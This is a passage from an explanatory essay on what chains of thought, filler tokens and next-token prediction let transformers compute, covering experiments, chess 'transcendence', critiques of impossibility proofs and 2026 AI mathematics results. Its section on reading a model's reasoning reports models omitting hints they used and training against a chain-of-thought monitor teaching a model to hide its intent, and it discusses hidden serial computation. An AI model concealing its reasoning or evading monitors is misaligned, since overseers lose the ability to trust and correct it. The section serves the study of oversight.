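Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. By the time of the shuffle, some sentence usually stated the answer, and the model only had to find it, as we would expect from the locality theorem. The result therefore doesn't show that order was unimportant while the model was reasoning.

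Shuffling the chain's individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the whole chain, although the answer still appeared intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. *Ceiling of a Task* attributes the drop to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. However, one of the paper's proofs shows that such a drop can't establish this explanation. The proof constructs two transformers that write identical chains, but after a shuffle one still answers perfectly while the other falls almost to chance. The drop may only mean that scrambled text is unfamiliar to these models.

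### Dots in place of reasoning

Some experiments seem to show that the content of a chain doesn't matter. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero when each digit position is summed separately, modulo 10. The items 10, 73 and 27 do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. On lists of 12 three-digit items, the model was always right when a row of dots came before the answer. Without the dots it was right 66% of the time, close to guessing, even with five times as much training.

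In the intended solution, the model adds up one pair of items at each dot. The next layer checks whether a third item completes a triple, and the final token checks whether there was a match at any dot. This takes only a few layers, because the computation at each dot doesn't depend on the others. On a second task, counting the pairs that add up to zero, accuracy was 93.6% with filler dots, 95.1% with a chain of thought and 78.7% with neither.

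Both of these tasks are in TC0, so their ceiling is 1 and the gain is consistent with the theorem on blank tokens.

Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Those trained only on dots reached about 71%, no better than without them. Models learned to use the dots when half the training texts replaced them with written sums of all the pairs, a method that works in parallel. When the written steps instead depended on earlier steps, the models failed to transfer what they had learned to dots in eight of nine runs. Pfau and colleagues concluded that language models would benefit from filler only if ordinary text taught them suitable parallel methods.

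### Frontier models without a chain

Larger models have since learned to use filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems. The models had to answer immediately after seeing the problem with no extra text, five copies of the problem, or the problem and a count from 1 to 300.

| Model | No extra text | Five copies | Counting to 300 |
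|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 22.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9.7% | 10.1% | 10.3% |

Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so filler recovered only a small part of the benefit of a chain of thought. On a set of arithmetic problems, using a count to 100 as filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, while ten copies of the problem raised it to 68%.

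Memorization can make such scores misleading. Without reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of older competition problems correctly regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had seen the answers. Greenblatt therefore used less common problems, on which accuracy fell as difficulty rose.

*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) converted such scores into time horizons. Without a chain of thought, Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that take a strong high-school student about 3.5 minutes. This horizon had been doubling every nine months. The human times are rough because Opus 4.5 estimated them.

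Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. In another task, the models had to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). Using a method that translates the network's internal vectors into tokens, the researchers could often read these numbers at the filler positions. The first fact appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were usually there but the sum was missing.

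The models also used this information. In a related task, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal data at 100 dots from one question to another. In 13% of cases, the model switched to the first question's answer.

For the equations with filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as in a single pass without filler, but spread over more positions. With a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to widen the computation without making it deeper, as the theory predicts.

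All of this is consistent with the theorems, which concern inputs that grow without bound. Large models have dozens of layers, and a competition problem may need only a handful of dependent steps.

### Solutions that training misses

In several of these experiments, suitable weights exist but training didn't find them. On the combination of four cups and a five-hour clock, a shallow circuit can solve every list, but the trained models got a quarter right. They had learned everything that can be computed by counting, which narrows the answer to four possibilities, and they guessed among those.

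A chain can also be too sparse. When *Ceiling of a Task* trained four-layer models to write only every second result on A5, they never did better than guessing. Each written step required combining just two rearrangements with the previous result, and four-layer models trained on all the intermediate results could follow about 30 rearrangements in one pass, so the obstacle must have been training. Models trained on final answers alone learned nothing on any of the four groups, even for lists of eight positions on the 60-hour clock.

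Inputs longer than those in training cause further failures. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, built a data set of 23 million logical statements with proofs or disproofs in the proof-checking language Lean. They trained some models to write the proof before deciding whether a statement is true, and others to decide immediately. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

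Writing proofs generally helped on two broad collections of statements, especially in larger models. On two narrower collections, models that answered immediately did better. One of these only requires checking whether a statement occurs in a list of alternatives, so writing a proof is unnecessary and adds opportunities for error. The other is about whether pigeons fit into holes when each pigeon may use only some of the holes. Its proofs can be exponentially long, and the 7-billion-parameter model that answered immediately beat its proof-writing counterpart by as much as 50 percentage points.

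The proof-writing models made fewer wrong classifications overall, but they often failed to finish long problems. The proofs came from a fixed search procedure. According to the Turing machine constructions, a transformer with a long enough context window could carry out this procedure exactly, but training on shorter proofs didn't produce a model that could do so reliably.

Tong and colleagues stress that their models copied proofs written by a program. Models that develop their own style of reasoning through reinforcement learning may behave differently.

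### Reading a model's reasoning

People who oversee language models often read a model's chain of thought to find out how it reached an answer. The theorems give this practice some support. On a task with a low ceiling, a model that answers accurately must have passed its intermediate results through the chain, because it can't do the work in a constant number of passes.

But the proofs don't require those results to be legible or the surrounding text to be true. A model tracking the five cups would compute the same answer if it replaced each row with a code name or surrounded the rows with a false explanation.

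On tasks with a ceiling of 1, the theorems don't guarantee that the computation goes through the chain. A planted hint, for example, can change an answer in a single pass. Brauer and colleagues describe experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models often failed to mention hints they had used, disclosing them less than 20% of the time in some settings. Baker and colleagues found that strong training against a monitor that read the chain could teach a model to hide its intent. Emmons and colleagues are more optimistic about tasks that require a chain, because models struggled to evade monitors there without substantial help.

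Another way to check is to examine a model's internal data. On their four tasks, Brauer and colleagues recovered 82% to 94% of the hidden intermediate values from the filler positions, using a language model to interpret the candidates. These tasks had clear intermediate values to look for, and less orderly reasoning may be harder to decode.

An automatic checker can verify a chain in one pass if the chain shows every row of cups. Each row depends only on the previous row and one rearrangement, so the checker can check all the steps in parallel. If the chain skips a long serial computation, the checker would have to redo that computation, which it can't do in one pass.

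The maximum length of a hidden computation also depends on the network's design. Researchers at Google DeepMind define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that doesn't pass through something readable, such as chain tokens. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this into a measure that could help AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits this depth. Some newer designs feed internal vectors back into the network in place of tokens. *Ceiling of a Task* shows that the necessity and depth theorems also apply to such vectors, so with enough of these steps a model could do long serial computations that never appear as text.

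## How capable could a system trained on prediction become?

If some computer program has general intelligence, a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn it from suitable data. Malach draws this conclusion from the universality theorem and applies it to any "intelligent agent that can be simulated by a computer". The conclusion does not specify where the data would come from.

### Training data from a program that already exists

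In Malach's proof, the training texts come from a predictor that already computes the target function. To train a generally intelligent predictor this way, we would first need a generally intelligent program. Malach acknowledges that records of long computations may be expensive or impossible to get.

This objection limits the theorem's practical value, but the theorem still matters because records of a program's steps are enough to copy it, while copying it from its answers alone can be infeasible. Generating one token at a time is not an obstacle in itself, so a skeptic who accepts that some program could be generally intelligent must argue that the data are unobtainable or the computation is too large.

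Malach's proof requires training texts with a token for every gate of a circuit, and human writing isn't that detailed. If human thinking is a kind of computation, people already run a generally intelligent program, but they write down only some of its results. A program that uses a billion gates to reach an answer would need training texts of a billion tokens each, and Malach's predictor, which has separate weights for every position, would need about 5 × 10¹⁷ weights. A transformer can reuse its weights and do more work per token, but its training texts must still show any steps that it can't infer from their results.

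A predictor can give answers that its training data don't contain. The learner that filled in the table for adding 1 to a binary number needed only two chains before it could add 1 to numbers that appeared in neither. A predictor that had learned general methods of reasoning could reach conclusions that nobody had written down. Whether human text contains enough examples of those methods for a predictor to learn them is an empirical question.

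### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it, so a system trained on human text could become more capable than the people who wrote it.

One example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The author of the list only has to choose two primes and multiply them, but a predictor that has just read 8,633 has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. If the primes came first, the predictor would only have to multiply them.

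In training, a predictor's loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to what came next. There are 21 two-digit primes, so a predictor that gives them equal probability has a loss of log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits on the 89. A predictor that can factor has a loss of at most one bit, because only the order of the two primes is uncertain. There are about 1.3 × 10²⁹⁷ primes with 300 digits, so guessing among them gives a loss of about 987 bits. No publicly known method can factor the product of two such primes on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

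Yudkowsky makes the same point with a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A cryptographic hash function turns a text into a short code that is very hard to reverse, so the list is easy to write but hard to predict. Lin and colleagues' theorem about formulas followed by their solutions makes this difference precise, under a standard assumption.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientific paper reports what an experiment showed, but a predictor must guess the result from the description of the experiment. Predicting a particular person's mistakes requires detailed knowledge of that person, even though the person makes them without trying. A writer may also spend days revising a paragraph that the network must predict with a single pass per token.

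### What the objective rewards and what a predictor attains

Yudkowsky concludes that GPT's training task is harder than "being an actual human". Several commenters objected that this compares two unlike things. How hard a task is depends on the performance required, and being human is also something people can keep getting better at. Predicting internet text almost perfectly is harder than functioning as a typical person, but predicting it badly is not. Yudkowsky endorsed a weaker reading, that the training task leaves room for improvement beyond human ability. Some of the critics accepted that claim but rejected the argument for it.

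A bounded predictor may never become as capable as the prediction objective allows. As another commenter pointed out, we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a particular system will reach. During training on text, the network predicts each token in a single pass, so the limits on what a single pass can compute apply unless the text includes the intermediate steps.

The reward for a rare skill can also be tiny. If one token in a billion is the first prime in a line with 300-digit primes, learning to factor would lower the average loss by less than a millionth of a bit per token. Even a large reward may not guide learning, as the parity problem shows. The objective therefore doesn't stop rewarding improvement at human level, but it doesn't guarantee that training gets that far.

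The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* distinguishes the training task from the system it produces. It compares AI training with the brain's prediction of what its senses will register next, and argues that a human is a predictor on the same levels as an AI. If so, calling a system a next-token predictor doesn't show whether it can reason.

### Playing better chess than the teachers

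A predictor can outperform everyone it learned from simply by leaving out their mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study k experts who each respond to an input x with an output y. Expert i chooses y with probability fᵢ(y|x), and a reward measures how good the output is. If each training example comes from a randomly chosen expert, a perfect learner with unlimited data ends up with the average

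f̄(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)) / k

If the predictor samples its outputs from this average, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, so it can't beat the best expert. Lowering the temperature, which makes the predictor favor the most probable output more strongly, can remove this limit. Near temperature zero, the predictor almost always picks the most probable output (greedy decoding), which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

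Suppose that three chess players each have one weak phase of the game:

| Phase | Player A | Player B | Player C | Probability of the best move in the average | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Best move | Best move | Blunder | 2/3 | Best move |
| Middle game | Best move | Blunder | Best move | 2/3 | Best move |
| Endgame | Blunder | Best move | Best move | 2/3 | Best move |

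If the phases are equally common, each player finds the best move two thirds of the time, and so does a predictor that samples from the average. A greedy predictor always finds the best move. But if all three players made the same blunder in the endgame, the greedy predictor would make it too.

A single expert is enough if the errors are random. For example, a player with 20 possible moves might pick one at random 90% of the time and otherwise play the best one. This player makes the best move only 14.5% of the time (0.1 + 0.9/20) and each of the other moves 4.5% of the time. A greedy predictor trained on enough of this player's games would always choose the best move, because it is the most likely one.

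To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess. The models received each game only as a list of moves, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model's training data included only games by players rated at or below a set maximum. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with maximums of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. In rating systems of this kind, a player rated 500 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 95%.

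The models earned these ratings in games against Stockfish, a chess program, so they might do somewhat differently against people. The pattern of improvement fits the explanation, though, because the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 gained most of its strength by avoiding serious errors in a few positions. In its games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

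The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that in common positions, these players' moves varied less than the moves in the lower-rated data sets. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random mistakes. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because there were only three data sets.

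The method can't find a good move that hardly any of the players would consider. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results concern the removal of errors and provide no evidence of new abstract reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this denoising from two other ways a model can surpass its sources: selecting the right expert's skill for each question, and generalizing beyond what any one expert can do. In experiments with simulated experts who each had their own area of knowledge, several kinds of diversity in the data helped a model surpass its sources.

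### Is human-like behavior too hard to learn?

The most ambitious negative result comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which presents a proof that no feasible method can learn human-like behavior from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them. Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, to find a program of at most K bits. The program only has to choose a human-like behavior slightly more often than random choice would. If 5 of 100 possible behaviors are human-like in each situation, random choice succeeds 5% of the time. The program's margin over random choice may shrink as the length n of a situation's description grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some constant d. The method doesn't have to find such a program every time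 it runs.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of random examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to determine which is the case. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the following procedure would solve it:

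1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the human behavior.
2. Run the learning method on the examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on new examples.
4. Repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beats guessing, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

Since no fast procedure can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method can't exist. They infer that AI systems produced in the near future will be at best "decoys", which seem similar to people until they are rigorously tested. They also infer that nobody can claim AGI is inevitable.

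Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the first step. Ingenia needs a method that learns human behavior, but the proof applies it to arbitrary strings and labels. If the method works on human behavior but fails on those, there is no contradiction. If the method must work on every distribution that a fast program can sample, the proof is valid. But it then shows only that some efficiently computable functions are infeasible to learn from examples, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

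The same proof would show that no feasible method can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, although neural networks have done this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. Many formulas have a structure that makes them easy to solve, and human behavior is highly structured too.

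One might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behavior includes hard functions because people can carry out algorithms. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for long algorithms. If the data include what they write down, learning may become easier, as it does in Malach's theorem. Without those notes, the problem may be hard only because the relevant information is missing. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but we can infer little from that about learning to think like a person.

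Nobody has proved that human behavior is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is. Van Rooij and colleagues are therefore right that mathematics doesn't make AGI inevitable, but their stronger claim, that learning human-like behavior is infeasible, also remains unproven.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts skeptical arguments into five kinds: that human-level language is uncomputable, that it takes too much computation, that it can't be learned from a feasible amount of data, that the models can't represent it, and that it isn't a computational process at all. Many of the arguments are about learning. For example, LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could in principle represent one, so the question is whether it can learn one from text.

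Guerzhoy also notes that evolution, a physical process, has already produced beings with human-level language. If producing them were computationally intractable, we would have to believe either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a reason to doubt the most general impossibility claims, but evolution took billions of years and did not learn from text, so we can infer little from it about the resources needed to train a predictor.

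### Limits inferred from the cost of one pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models and agents built on them can't do tasks above a certain complexity. Processing N tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers, takes roughly N²d operations, whatever the tokens mean. Sikka and Sikka found that Llama 3.2 3B used 109,243,372,873 operations for every 17-token prompt. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task that needs n³ operations or more, for some n smaller than N, the model will "unavoidably hallucinate".

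N²d limits the time for one pass, and a model runs a new pass for every token it writes. The proof applies the time hierarchy theorem as if N²d limited the model's total time. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 100,000 tokens of reasoning, attention makes about 10,000 times as many comparisons as in processing the prompt alone. Chains of reasoning whose length is polynomial in the input length are enough for every problem in P, including those that need n³ steps or more.

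Sikka and Sikka's matrix multiplication example doesn't fit their argument. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ operations, but the prompt has to contain all 2n² entries. Its length N is therefore at least 2n², so one pass takes at least 4n⁴d operations, which is more than the multiplication needs. Faster methods also exist. According to Aaronson, OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the best methods need only about n^2.25 operations. A single pass is limited by its small number of sequential steps, not its total number of operations.

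Sikka and Sikka also argue that one agent can't reliably check another's work. Their example is checking whether a claimed route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every other route would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons, but a standard algorithm that stores the best partial routes needs only about 400 million operations. An agent that can run code could use this algorithm to get the answer in seconds.

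They doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, partly because each pass does the same amount of computation as before and partly because models write far fewer tokens than many tasks require. The theorems on chains of thought answer the first concern. The second is a real practical limit. For example, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and a list of them may not fit in a model's context window. But a person would have to make just as many moves, and a short program can print them all.

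Sikka and Sikka concede that several language models working together can do more than one model can alone. This weakens their claim about agents, because running one model many times, with each run reading the output of the last, is another way to combine the same computations.

### Results in 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) called it a central conjecture in discrete geometry. OpenAI's later *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that solved or substantially advanced ten more long-standing problems, in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity.

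On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in every dimension. 张 (2026) reported in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that OpenAI's model found the proof on October 18 and that a Lean version was ready the next day.

In November, an AI system proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with vastly fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls a 2019 proof attempt that turned out to be wrong. Later that month, Aaronson described AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the lower bound for matrix multiplication. He had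 not expected any lower bound with an exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

These results show that a system built on a next-token predictor can solve some major open problems in mathematics. They don't directly test the claim of van Rooij and colleagues, which concerns human-like behavior across all situations.

They are also not evidence about pure prediction, because reinforcement learning and tools helped shape the leading systems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's September result about the equations of fluid flow, at a cost of millions of dollars. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), explains that PSI found its proof with an internal research system that ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model.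 PSI also published a complete Lean version of the proof.

Many agents can explore different approaches in parallel, a proof checker catches their errors, and reinforcement learning trains a model on its own reasoning chains. The published results don't show how much each contributed.

Chess gives a rough idea of how large the difference can be. Zhang and colleagues' models learned only by predicting human games and reached a rating of about 1,500, roughly the level of an ordinary club player. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning on games against itself, far surpassed the best earlier chess programs. The comparison is not controlled, because AlphaZero also searched through possible moves and used much more computation.
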